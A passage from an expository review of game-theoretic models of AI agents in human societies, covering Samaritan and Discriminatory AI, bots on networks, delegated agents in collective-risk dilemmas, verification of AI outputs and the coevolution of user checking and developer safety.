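Booker and colleagues conclude that Samaritan AI is better in "slow-moving" societies, where β is small, and Discriminatory AI in fast-moving ones. With 35 agents, Discriminatory AI becomes the better design at a β of about 0.72. With ten agents, it does so only at about 0.86, where cooperation has practically disappeared under both designs. A more accurate conclusion would be that Discriminatory AI is better when β is large and there are enough agents.

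The threshold of 0.31 also depends on the size of the payoffs, because β is always multiplied by a payoff. If every payoff doubled, the threshold would halve. To apply the result to a real society, someone would have to measure how strongly people there respond to a known difference in payoff.

### When the population does not settle on one strategy

Fixation probabilities are slightly awkward to use for Samaritan AI. Even when every person defects, people can still copy the AI agents, so cooperation keeps reappearing, but calculating fixation probabilities means treating that population as being in a resting state.

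Booker and colleagues also analyse an infinite population, which avoids this problem. People start cooperating by copying cooperators or Samaritan agents, and they start defecting by copying defectors. In the donation game, the two flows balance when the share of people who cooperate is

x = (M/N)/(e^(βc) − 1),

or everyone cooperates if this comes to more than 1. With one Samaritan agent for every ten people and c = 1, about 95 per cent of people cooperate at β = 0.1, 29 per cent at β = 0.3 and 6 per cent at β = 1. Cooperation therefore declines gradually as β rises, with no sudden collapse at 0.31. Everyone cooperates only if AI agents make up at least 1 − e^(−βc) of the whole population, which is 63 per cent at β = 1.

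So the effect of Samaritan AI depends heavily on people's willingness to copy machines. The journal version of the study, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), adds that if people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation is higher when they disregard how well the AI performs. The balance of flows explains why, since cooperation at β = 1 rises from 6 to 11 per cent if people copy a Samaritan agent half the time, whatever it earns. But people may treat AI agents worse than humans, and *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) notes that people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with bots.

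Discriminatory AI depends instead on correctly recognising who cooperates. Suppose the agents misjudge a fraction e of cooperators and the same fraction of defectors. The condition for cooperation to yield more than defection becomes M(b(1 − 2e) − c) > (N − 1)c + b. In the worked case, the minimum number of agents rises from 35 to 47 if they misjudge one person in ten, and to 74 if they misjudge one in five. No number of agents is enough in this case if e is 0.375 or more.

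### Networks

People usually deal with a few neighbours rather than a whole population. Booker and colleagues repeated their simulations on a square lattice of 2,500 agents, most with four neighbours, and on scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, where a few hubs have far more links than everyone else. They placed the AI agents at random and set b = 2 and c = 1. Samaritan AI again produced high cooperation at β = 0.1, and cooperation increased with the number of AI agents. When β was high, Samaritan AI did little more than prevent complete defection on the scale-free networks.

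They take this as a sign that the network's shape does not affect the final result, although they call the scale-free results preliminary and did not try placing agents at the hubs. Their choice of payoffs may also have hidden an effect of network shape. On a lattice, cooperators can survive without any AI by forming clusters in which they mostly meet each other, but only if the benefit b is much larger than the cost c. Here b was only twice c, so there were probably few clusters for AI agents to help or harm.

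Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, used a lattice in which each player had eight neighbours. They included games in which clusters sustained cooperation, which in donation-game terms required b to be more than about 8.7 times c. In these games, adding cooperative bots reduced cooperation among people who imitated success closely. Defectors next to a bot could exploit it and earn more, so their neighbours copied them and the clusters broke up. When b was too small for clusters to survive, bots increased human cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10 per cent even when half the population were bots.

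Bots that sometimes defected did more to raise cooperation. In another version of the model, each player has a probability of cooperating, and people copy that probability rather than the latest action. The bots cooperated 90 per cent of the time. When a bot defected, it could earn more than the defectors around it, and a neighbour who copied it acquired a 90 per cent tendency to cooperate. Cooperation on the lattice then rose with the number of bots, even under strong imitation. This result depends on the questionable assumption that people can see a bot's underlying tendency when all it has done is defect.

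### Agents that never change strategy

Theorists were studying agents with fixed behaviour, which they call zealots or committed individuals, well before they applied the idea to AI. Si and colleagues cite work by Naoki Masuda in 2012, and by Alessio Cardillo and Masuda in 2020, among studies in which zealous cooperators help cooperation only if imitation is weak. They also cite a 2016 study by Matsuzawa, Tanimoto and Fukuda, which had already found that such cooperators can destroy cooperation on a network. Samaritan AI is a zealot, so its successes and failures in these models have little to do with intelligence.

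Discriminatory AI is closer to a third party that punishes defectors. Among people, such punishment creates a second dilemma, because the punisher gives up some of their own payoff while everyone else benefits. Booker and colleagues point out that the AI in their model has no such loss. In reality, somebody would have to pay for the agents and the information they use to judge people.

The choice of game matters too. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, modelled agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. Guo and colleagues found that cooperative agents had a limited impact in the prisoner's dilemma. In two milder games, a minority of agents could bring about full human cooperation:

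- In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the best reply to a defector.
- In the snowdrift game, it is the other way round. Cooperating is the best reply to a defector, because somebody has to clear the road.

In the stag hunt, cooperating becomes a person's best reply when enough others reliably cooperate. In the snowdrift game, a person's best reply to an agent that refuses to help can be to do the work themselves, so an AI design that looks antisocial may increase human cooperation. Guo and colleagues also found that adding agents can disrupt cooperation and that agents at network hubs are especially influential.

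### Too many agents

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) derives formulas for the best number of bots in a network. In the model, everyone has k neighbours, and bots occupy some positions, chosen at random. A person reconsidering their strategy imitates a human neighbour, more likely one with a high payoff. People don't copy bots in the basic model, so the bots affect only payoffs and who meets whom.

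They compare two kinds of bot. Neutral bots do nothing and give nobody any payoff. Tit-for-tat-like bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which makes them the same as Discriminatory AI. When selection is weak and b is less than k times c, cooperation is too costly for clusters alone to favour it, and bots must exceed a minimum share of the network:

- tit-for-tat-like bots: (kc − b)/(b(k − 1));
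- neutral bots: (kc − b)/(c(k − 1)).

With four neighbours, b = 3 and c = 1, this is one ninth for tit-for-tat-like bots and one third for neutral ones. In a large well-mixed population, Discriminatory AI would need a share of more than one third for cooperation to earn more than defection, so the network makes it much easier for such AI to promote cooperation.

A bot that does nothing can help people cooperate. It takes a place that a defector might have held and leaves the people around it with fewer neighbours, which makes small groups of cooperators easier to sustain. But too many bots keep cooperators apart and prevent cooperation from spreading to defectors, so cooperation is highest at an intermediate share of bots.

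Fu and colleagues simulated networks of 800 nodes, each with four neighbours, at a c/b of about 0.29. The best bot share was between 40 and 50 per cent. Their approximate formula gives 42 per cent cooperation with no bots. At a bot share of 45 per cent, it gives about 56 per cent cooperation with neutral bots and about 78 per cent with tit-for-tat-like bots.

These are large numbers of bots, and the formulas assume that payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. Fu and colleagues also simulated bots controlled by large language models, and again found a minimum and a best number of bots. The other players still followed the imitation rule, so these simulations tested how the model treats bots but not its assumptions about people.

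### More cooperation but less payoff

Promoting cooperation usually makes people better off, but not always. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, studied bots that add a fixed amount to the payoff of every person next to them, or subtract a fixed amount, whether or not that person cooperates. The bots don't play the game themselves. A platform's bots might similarly promote or demote posts.

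In a well-mixed population, such bots cannot sustain cooperation. Everyone receives the same bonus or penalty from them, so defectors still earn more than cooperators.

Bots that treat cooperators and defectors alike still affect them unequally on a lattice. Most isolated cooperators disappear early in the simulation, leaving a few small clusters surrounded by defectors. The bots then mostly have defectors as neighbours, so both penalties and rewards go mainly to defectors. In a mild dilemma, where about 58 per cent of people cooperated without bots, a 10 per cent share of bots that imposed the largest penalty was enough to maintain high cooperation. Bots that gave large rewards reduced cooperation below its level without bots.

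The bots also reduced total payoffs as their number grew, even where cooperation stayed high. Each bot takes the place of a person who could have cooperated, so its neighbours lose the benefit of that partnership. Penalties reduce payoffs further. In a harsher dilemma, rewarding bots failed to support cooperation but raised total payoffs directly. Someone who measured success only by cooperation would choose penalties in both cases, but people might well prefer rewards.

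He and colleagues then let the bots treat cooperators and defectors differently. Cooperation depended on how much better the bots treated cooperators, not on whether they used rewards or penalties, but rewards left people with higher payoffs. This is a good argument for Discriminatory bots that reward cooperators, provided the bots can tell who is cooperating.

### AI effort in place of human effort

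Help can also reduce cooperation by making it unnecessary. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a collective-risk dilemma, a game that resembles climate negotiations. Each member of a group has some money and can contribute a fraction c of it. If enough members contribute, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If too few do, everyone loses everything with probability r.

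A contribution changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. In that case, it costs the fraction c and avoids an expected loss of the fraction r, so it is worth making if r is larger than c. If AI agents already contribute enough, people don't have this reason to contribute.

The simulations fit this logic. When the risk was high, human cooperation fell sharply if the agents were cooperative and rose to compensate if they were not. When the risk was low, cooperative agents made groups much more successful, while human cooperation stayed about the same. Terrucha and colleagues conclude that the value of adding AI agents depends on assessing the risk correctly.

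The lower cooperation in the high-risk case isn't necessarily a failure, since people keep what they would have contributed while the agents contribute. It becomes a failure if the group comes to rely on agents that later stop contributing, which cannot happen in this model because the agents' behaviour is fixed.

### Generous offers and strict refusals

In all these games, people and AI agents can choose between the same two actions, but in many real dealings, such as hiring, the two sides have different roles. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues studied such roles with the ultimatum game in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026). A proposer offers part of a sum of money to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

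In the model the sum is 1, and there are 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who imitate only others in the same role. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1. Strict receivers refuse anything below 0.5, and lenient receivers accept either offer. Song and colleagues added three kinds of AI agent:

- Samaritan proposers always offer 0.5.
- Samaritan receivers always refuse less than 0.5.
- Discriminatory proposers offer 0.5 to strict receivers and 0.1 to lenient ones.

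Samaritan receivers promoted fairness much more than Samaritan proposers did. Strict receivers reject low offers, so a proposer who makes one gets nothing instead of 0.9, which gives human proposers a reason to offer more. Human receivers have no such reason to become strict when they face a generous proposer, because strict and lenient receivers get the same payoff. At β = 0.1, a single Samaritan receiver was enough to make both human populations fair in the long run. A single Samaritan proposer made only the human proposers fair, and at β = 100 no number of Samaritan proposers was enough.

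Discriminatory proposers did better under strong selection because they gave strict players higher payoffs. Song and colleagues report that at β = 100 about eight of them were enough, compared with 58 Samaritan receivers.

The exact thresholds are doubtful. With 58 strict agents and 100 lenient people, a low offer still earns an average of 0.57, more than the 0.5 from a fair one. Recalculating the fixation probabilities from the published formulas gives thresholds of about 76 Samaritan receivers and 13 Discriminatory proposers. Far fewer Discriminatory proposers are still needed, so the main comparison holds. But near these thresholds, a new strategy's chance of taking over an established fair or unfair population is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so a real population would stay where it started and its long-run average would be irrelevant.

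Song and colleagues also varied the payoffs, the number of agents and β. Mutual fairness was nearly certain in about 88 per cent of the cases with Samaritan agents and about half of those with Discriminatory proposers. The difference doesn't show that Samaritan AI is more robust, because the Samaritan cases allowed up to 100 AI agents in each role, while the Discriminatory cases allowed them only as proposers.

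### Whether the helpful designs would survive

These models all rank AI designs by their effect on people, but they don't show that the best design for people would remain in use, because the number of agents stays the same however badly the agents do.

Helpful agents can earn less than others in these games. In Si and colleagues' simulations, cooperative bots had the lowest average payoffs, below those of both cooperating and defecting people. In the ultimatum game, a strict receiver who meets only low offers earns nothing, while a lenient one earns 0.1 from each. If owners kept or dropped agents according to these payoffs, they would drop the helpful ones before human behaviour had time to change.

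Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the agents' designers, whose self-interest might lead to different behaviour. They also defend fixed agents as realistic, since companies want to guarantee what a product does and may find it dangerous to let it keep learning while in use. That defence is reasonable, but only for the lifetime of one version, because a company can change the next version if the current one is unprofitable.

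The models are more useful if a government or platform pays for the agents and keeps their number constant. The agents' survival then depends on the budget, and the models can help compare what each design achieves for its cost. In the worked example, if all 100 people defect, ten Samaritan agents spend a total of 1,000 units each time they meet everyone, while ten Discriminatory agents spend nothing. Song and colleagues mention such costs but leave them out of their model.

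Without a sponsor, a second intensity of selection also matters, which is how strongly profits influence the designs companies copy. It can differ from β, the intensity of selection for people. Samaritan AI does the most good where payoffs have little influence on people's choices, but companies in the same society may follow profits very closely and abandon it.

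## Models in which people choose or program the AI that acts for them

In the games above, a researcher decides how the AI agents behave. In practice, people often pick an agent, adjust its settings or tell it what to aim for. The agent's design then becomes part of its owner's strategy, and it spreads if owners who use it earn more than other people. Its effects on everyone else influence its spread only if they also affect the owner.

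In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with other people, and adoption determines how common each agent is. The paper contrasts this with the model of Samaritan and Discriminatory AI, where the agents are an extra population of opponents. Moral AI changes which actions are possible, and therefore which human preferences are advantageous. The mix of preferences in the population can change even though no individual becomes less moral.

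Instructions can spread in the same way as agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who choose and prompt AI assistants and copy users whose assistants perform better. With moderate selection and some random changes, no combination of assistant and prompt takes over permanently, and the population fluctuates around a typical mix.

### A public goods game with AI neighbours

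Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, compared three policies for AI agents, one of which lets users control them. The journal npj Complexity later published the study, according to Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?*

The simulation has 1,024 players, who stand for people. Each player has a probability of contributing 1 to a common pool, and this probability starts at 0.5. In every generation, each player plays five games as the central member of a group of five, and only the central player's payoff counts. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and about one in a hundred offspring gets a new, random probability of contributing. Hintze and Adami replaced a share ρ of the central player's neighbours with AI agents, which do not evolve. They ran each condition 100 times for 10,000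 generations.

A player who contributes 1 gets r/5 back, where r is the factor that multiplies the pool, so contributing pays only if r is above 5. The policies were:

- Mandatory cooperation: AI agents always contribute.
- User control: each player has a second probability, which also evolves and determines how often the AI agents around them contribute.
- Mimicry: AI agents contribute with the same probability as the central player.

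The table gives the central player's payoff when r = 3 and all four neighbours are AI agents.

| What the AI neighbours do | Player contributes | Player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 2 | 2.4 |
| Never contribute | −0.4 | 0 |
| Copy the player | 2 | 0 |

Mandatory cooperation raised total contributions only in proportion to the number of AI agents. It did not make players more willing to contribute, because these agents, like Samaritan AI, help everyone equally.

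Under user control, a player can choose between the first two rows as well as between the columns. The best combination, with a payoff of 2.4, is to keep one's own money and have the AI agents contribute. Players evolved to do this, and the value of r at which they began to contribute their own money did not change.

This result depends on the agents bearing the cost of their own contributions. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who programs an AI-driven car to let them merge from a slip road and loses nothing when that car waits. If users had to pay instead, each agent's contribution would cost 1 and return only r/5, so users would set their agents to contribute nothing. The model therefore fits people who exploit AI agents at someone else's expense better than it fits people who buy an agent and pay for what it does.

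### Why mimicry changes the incentive

With mimicry, a player who contributes also causes some neighbours to contribute. If there are on average 4ρ AI agents among the neighbours, contributing adds 1 + 4ρ contributions to the pool, while the player pays for only one of them. Contributing pays if

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The threshold drops from 5 with no AI agents to 2.5 when a quarter of neighbours are AI agents and to about 1.7 when half are. If all neighbours are mimics, a player gains by contributing whenever r is above 1, so the dilemma disappears. The simulations matched this formula.

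Hintze and Adami acknowledge that perfect copying is an idealisation and leave open how agents would learn what a player is about to do. But the copying doesn't need to be perfect. If the agents misread one player in ten and half the neighbours are agents, the threshold rises only from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A bigger problem is that users would not choose mimics. A player surrounded by mimics earns at most 2 in the example, while a player who replaces them with agents that always contribute can earn 2.4. If everyone is free to do this, selection will restore the outcome seen under user control. Mimicry works in the model because the policy applies to everyone, so Hintze and Adami present it as an option for governments.

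### Delegates in the collective-risk dilemma

Owners have a better reason to choose cooperative agents if failure would hurt them directly. In the collective-risk dilemma, for example, members of a group that contributes too little risk losing all they have left.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, modelled a version with several rounds. Each of six members starts with 40 and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. The target is 120, and the risk of losing everything if the group misses it is 90 per cent. Five strategies compete in a population of 100:

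- Always-0, always-2 and always-4 pay in the same amount every round.
- Reciprocal starts with 2, then pays in 0, 2 or 4 if the others paid in 0, 2 or 4 on average in the previous round.
- Compensating also starts with 2, but pays in 4, 2 or 0 in those cases.

If all six members pay in 2 every round, they reach exactly 120 and keep 20 each. If one player never pays and the other five always pay in 2, the account stops at 100 and the free rider can expect to keep only 4. Free riding succeeds if one of the others makes up the difference by paying in 4 every round. The group then reaches the target, the free rider keeps 40 and the generous player has nothing left.

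When nobody makes mistakes, the population spends about a third of its time using each of the always-2, reciprocal and compensating strategies. When these strategies play each other, everyone contributes 2, so selection does not favour any of them over the others.

Delegation also makes no difference without mistakes in Terrucha and colleagues' model, where it differs from playing for oneself only in when mistakes can occur. People who play for themselves can make a mistake in any round, while people who delegate can make one only beforehand, by picking the wrong ready-made agent or entering a wrong setting when they program their own. The agent then carries out its strategy perfectly.

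A calculation shows why ready-made agents have an advantage. Suppose each decision has a 10 per cent chance of error and everyone else pays in 2 every round. Someone who means to do the same without an agent has a 65 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds. Someone who programs an agent has to get two relevant settings right, the opening payment and the response to others' paying in 2, so the chance of a mistake in either is 19 per cent. For someone choosing among five ready-made agents, the chance of a mistake that matters is only about 5 per cent, because two of the four wrong choices would also pay in 2. However, a wrong agent can do more damage than a single slip, because it may repeat the mistake in every round.

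The simulations favoured delegation up to the following error rates:

| Result | Self-programmed agents | Ready-made agents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reach the target more often than without delegation | 16% | 45% |
| Groups pay in more than without delegation | 10% | 18% |
| Most people delegate if they have the choice | 9% | 38% |

Groups with delegates can therefore succeed more often while paying in less on average.

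Mistakes also help the selfish strategy. A group that aims for exactly 120 can fail after one missed payment unless someone compensates. Fair groups therefore fail more often, and fairness loses much of its advantage. When everyone delegates, always-0 becomes the most common strategy at an error rate of about 18 per cent with self-programmed agents and 30 per cent with ready-made ones.

In the model, compensating agents remain about as common as reciprocal and always-2 agents as the error rate rises, although one might expect them to do best when others make mistakes. A likely reason is that an agent that makes up for accidental shortfalls also makes up for deliberate ones, which leaves its owner worse off. The model therefore gives little reason to expect owners to prefer compensating agents to other fair ones.

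The prediction that delegation will spread is less well supported than the explanation of why mistakes matter. Terrucha and colleagues used the same error rate for people with and without agents because they had no data to justify different rates. Agents in the model also cost nothing to use and never make mistakes during the game, whereas an agent built on a language model could misread the situation in any round.

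People may also choose agents for reasons other than payoff. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), a laboratory study with the same five agents, participants chose cooperative agents more often than theory predicted. Han and colleagues suggest that very unequal gains in such experiments may explain why most participants said they would rather play for themselves.

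### Relying on AI without checking it

In these models, owners know what an agent has earned them. It is often harder to tell whether an AI system's work is any good. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, examines what happens when checking takes effort and unchecked errors spread to others. Hila describes five strategies for using AI:

- Reflective augmentation: users look for objections to an answer and accept it only once they can reconstruct the reasoning.
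- Collaborative synthesis: users set the goals and develop the work with the AI over several rounds.
- Supervisory verification: users check facts, sources and consistency before using an output.
- Selective offloading: users match the amount of checking to the stakes.
- Instrumental delegation: users accept outputs by default unless an error is obvious.

Users switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. People who stop checking notice fewer errors, which can give them less reason to start again.

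Hila models the wider problem as a prisoner's dilemma between responsible users, who check when necessary, and delegative users, who prioritize speed. Everyone benefits when trustworthy work is available, but each user bears the effort of their own checking.

Small groups may face an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose members of a project team can either disclose their use of AI and record their sources, or do neither. Hila treats this as a coordination game, in which each member does best by matching the others. Either choice is stable once everyone makes it, but everyone prefers the one with disclosure. An agreement may therefore be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma people would still gain by breaking it.

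Hila describes three possible equilibria for society as a whole. In delegation lock-in, even careful users give up checking because they can't keep pace with the others. In stratified assurance, a minority of careful users persists. In high-integrity provenance, institutions change the payoffs with audits, penalties and rules about recording sources.

Hila represents the value of relying on AI as

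U(n) = P(n)/C + g × n,

where n is the share of people who do so, P(n) is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and g is the gain from working in the same way as others. Quality may rise at first, but falls once errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensible choices can lead to lock-in. Checked work has a quality of 1 and takes an effort of 1. Unchecked work takes half the effort, and its quality falls steadily from 0.9 when nobody else relies on AI to 0.4 when everyone does. Each person's benefit is quality divided by effort, plus g times the share of others who work the same way, where g is 0.4 for both ways of working. When everyone checks, each person gets 1.4, but the first to stop checking gets 1.8. When nobody checks, each person gets 1.2, and the first to start checking again gets only 1. Each person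 does better by not checking, however many others check, so everyone ends up with 1.2 instead of 1.4.

If g is zero, the same population settles with 80 per cent relying on AI. At that point, the quality of unchecked work has fallen so far that an individual does equally well by checking. Falling quality therefore limits reliance on AI unless people gain enough from doing what others do, or the errors damage checked work too. Hila ranks the payoffs but does not measure them, so the strength of these effects remains unknown.

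The dilemma also affects which AI designs spread. Hila argues that companies have an incentive to make outputs seem trustworthy, for example by making them fluent and confident, rather than make them easy to verify. If few users check, a design with confident outputs can take users from a more accurate one.

### Agents that schedule electricity use

AI agents may help their owners' neighbours more than their owners, even when owners can measure an agent's value on their electricity bills. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that decide when to run household appliances. Electricity costs more when many people use it at once, so households could save money by taking turns.

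In one example, two households each want to run an appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. If both do, each pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, both electricity bills fall to $250, but the household that waits suffers an inconvenience worth $300. The total cost, including the inconvenience, falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that waits is $50 worse off. If they took turns waiting, each household's average cost would be $400.

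Perera and colleagues simplify this into a repeated game. Each household bears a cost of 1 if both choose the preferred time. If only one waits, it bears 1 + p and the other nothing, with p between 0 and 1. If both wait, each bears 2 + p. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Three strategies matter:

- Never wait.
- Start at the preferred time, then copy the other household's last choice.
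- Start by waiting, then copy the other household's last choice.

The two copying strategies take turns when they meet. This can benefit both households only if p is smaller than δ, because the household that waits first has to expect enough future rounds to make up for waiting.

Perera and colleagues applied the replicator equation to two populations, with each household playing only against members of the other population. They ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points with p = 0.5. Households mostly ended up never waiting at δ = 0.51, while more of them took turns at δ = 0.95.

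They then gave the agents an extra reward during learning for accepting a cost that lowered other people's prices. An agent received this reward only when its own costs and everyone's average costs were both below their usual level. The agents needed to know only total demand and prices. When both populations used such agents, they took turns even at δ = 0.51, and average costs fell by about 25 per cent.

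When only one population adopted the agents, both still had lower costs than with no adopters. Perera and colleagues conclude that people can adopt the agents without a disadvantage, whether or not others do. But at low values of δ, non-adopters gained more, because the adopters' agents were more likely to wait first. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51, the household that waits first bears an average cost of 0.993, hardly less than the 1 it would bear without turn-taking, while the other bears 0.507. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, people without an AI delegate also gained slightly more on average (0.218) than those who used one (0.201).

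An agent that saves its owner money will not necessarily spread, because imitation depends on who does better, and neighbours without one can save even more. The replicator analysis holds each population's adoption fixed and lets only its scheduling strategies evolve, so it cannot test this.

For a rough test using these payoffs, suppose adopters and non-adopters belong to one population and copy whoever has lower costs. Adopters wait first when they meet non-adopters, and two adopters decide at random who waits first. Non-adopters take turns with adopters but not with each other. With p = 0.5, adoption then settles at about 92 per cent if δ is 0.95, but at less than 3 per cent if δ is 0.51. Copying could therefore keep a useful agent rare even though every adopter is better off than before anyone adopted it.

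### When owners' choices serve the group

Owners select cooperative agents when enough of the benefit returns to them. If a cooperative act requires the owner to give up c and produces a total benefit B, of which the owner receives a share s, the owner gains when sB is greater than c. The group gains whenever B is greater than c, so owners reject designs that would benefit it when B is between c and c/s.

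In the public goods game with r = 3, a contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to the owner who makes it, so owners prefer agents that contribute nothing. In the collective-risk dilemma, an owner with 20 left avoids an expected loss of 18 if a payment of 2 brings the account from 118 to 120. Owners will want an agent that makes this payment, though they would prefer someone else's agent to make it.

Having only a few AI advisers does not by itself remove a dilemma, although a company whose agent serves many people might take more of the benefit into account than any one owner would. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies populations in which a few language models guide people's choices. It proves that in some one-shot games the models' combined advice leads to exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, meaning the outcomes in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

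The company's market share could matter if its users often meet each other. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose that a company tries to maximise its users' total payoff and that its users are a share m of everyone. Each time an agent cooperates, the company's users lose 1 and gain 3m on average, so a Samaritan design benefits them as a group if m is above one third. But an individual user who switches to an agent that always defects gains 1 per meeting. Users who compare payoffs will leave, and the company's share will shrink until the Samaritan design no longer benefits its remaining users as a group.

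A Discriminatory design avoids this problem if the agents can recognise each other. Its users gain 2 whenever they meet, and a user who stops using it loses that gain and cannot exploit those who stay. Owners would then select a design that also serves the group. But if a defecting agent could pass as a cooperative one, its owner would gain 3 instead of 2, and selection would favour the imitator.

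## Models in which users and AI developers adapt to each other

Users can choose only among the AI designs that developers offer, and developers decide what to offer partly based on what users accept. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model both sides of this relationship. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, while developers decide whether to make it safe. Members of each group copy their more successful peers. The model describes coevolution in the strict sense because each group's success depends on what the other does.

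### Trust as checking less often

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that someone who trusts a partner checks the partner's actions less often. An observer can measure this without knowing what anyone thinks or feels, and the same measure works for people, companies and AI agents. Economists often measure trust by how much people cooperate instead, for example by how much money they hand to a stranger who may keep it. Perret and colleagues object that this confuses trust with one of its effects.

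One drawback of the definition of trust that Bashir and colleagues use is that it also covers people who stop checking because it is too much work. Their model produces many such users when checking takes a lot of effort. Checking can mean looking up how a regulator has audited a system, or verifying individual answers, as in Hila's model.

### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

A user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer's system is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Users have five strategies:

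- Always adopt: use the system in every round and never check.
- Never adopt: refuse the system in every round.
- Tit-for-tat: adopt in the first round, check in every round, and adopt again only if the system was safe last time.
- Trust after checking: play tit-for-tat until the system has been safe three times in a row, then keep adopting and check with a probability of 25 per cent. If a check shows that the system is unsafe, go back to tit-for-tat.
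- Distrust after checking: play tit-for-tat until the system has been unsafe three times in a row, then keep refusing and check with a probability of 25 per cent. If a check shows that the system is safe, go back to tit-for-tat.

In the main example, a user gains 4 from a safe system, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and loses k for each check. A developer gains 4 whenever a user adopts. A safe developer loses 0.5 per round even if nobody adopts, and an unsafe developer incurs a penalty of 0.1 per round of adoption. The table gives average payoffs per round.

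| User strategy | User, safe system | User, unsafe system | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trust after checking | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrust after checking | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k | 3.5 | 0.39 |

The number 0.475 comes from three certain checks and a quarter of the other seven, or 4.75 checks in ten rounds.

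### How many users have to check

Suppose that all users adopt at first and that a share x never check. A safe developer earns 3.5, and an unsafe one earns 3.9x + 0.39(1 − x). Safe design therefore earns more by

3.11 − 3.51x,

which is positive while x is below about 0.89. It is enough for about one user in nine to check, because an unsafe developer loses nine of ten rounds of revenue from each user who does, while skipping safety gains only 0.4 per round from the others.

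Safe design earns more as long as the share of users who never check is below a threshold. That threshold depends much more on the cost of safety than on the number of rounds. It is 79 per cent with two rounds and 90 per cent with a hundred, but would fall from 89 to 46 per cent if the cost of safety rose from 0.5 to 2.

### Why checking declines once AI is safe

When every system is safe, all adopters gain 4, but checking reduces that gain, so users who never check end up with more than those who do. They also benefit from other users' checks, which makes checking a public good, a problem that Lo and Zhao address in their growth model. Other users copy those who never check until this group makes up more than 89 per cent of users. Unsafe design then earns developers more than safe design and spreads, and eventually checking becomes worthwhile again.

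How far unsafe AI has to spread first depends on the cost of a check. The payoffs above give the best choice for a user at different shares of unsafe developers:

| Cost of a check | Always adopt | Use a checking strategy | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 7% unsafe | 7–97% | above 97% |
| 0.5 | below 51% | 51–92% | above 92% |
| 1 | below 80% | 80–84% | above 84% |

Bashir and colleagues ran the replicator equation from an even mix of strategies. When checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly, developers soon all became safe, and distrust after checking became the most common user strategy. When checking subtracted 0.5, both populations cycled: users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and more vigilant users then spread and made safety profitable again. When it subtracted 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers exploited this, and users abandoned AI.

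Full safety cannot be permanent at these parameter values if checking reduces a user's payoff at all, because the share of users who never check keeps growing. If checking reduces the payoff only slightly, the share grows slowly, so the simulation may have ended before the safe period did.

Under the replicator equation, the populations cycle without settling around a mixture of strategies at which neither side can gain by switching. At a checking cost of 0.5, 89 per cent of users in this mixture always adopt, 11 per cent use distrust after checking, and 51 per cent of developers are unsafe. At a cost of 0.1, the mixture is similar, but the checkers use trust after checking and only 7 per cent of developers are unsafe. The share of checkers around the mixture depends only on the developers' payoffs, so a lower checking cost leads to fewer unsafe developers but not to more checking.

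Bashir and colleagues exclude these mixtures from their list of possible equilibria, apparently because of sign errors. They instead connect the cycles to a mixture of users who always adopt and users who never adopt. That mixture requires a penalty at least as large as the cost of safety, but the penalty in these simulations is only a fifth of that cost.

When checking costs 1, it is the best choice only if between 80 and 84 per cent of developers are unsafe. A modest rise in that share makes refusing AI the better choice, which explains why adoption collapses. Above a cost of about 1.07, checking is never the best choice. Once nobody adopts AI, safe design does not return, because a developer who becomes safe pays 0.5 and gains no customers.

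### When the penalty is large enough

Bashir and colleagues identify three stable long-run regimes:

- Unsafe AI that nobody adopts, which is stable if unsafe AI harms its users.
- Unsafe AI that everyone adopts, which is stable if it still benefits users on balance and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Safe AI that everyone adopts, which is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

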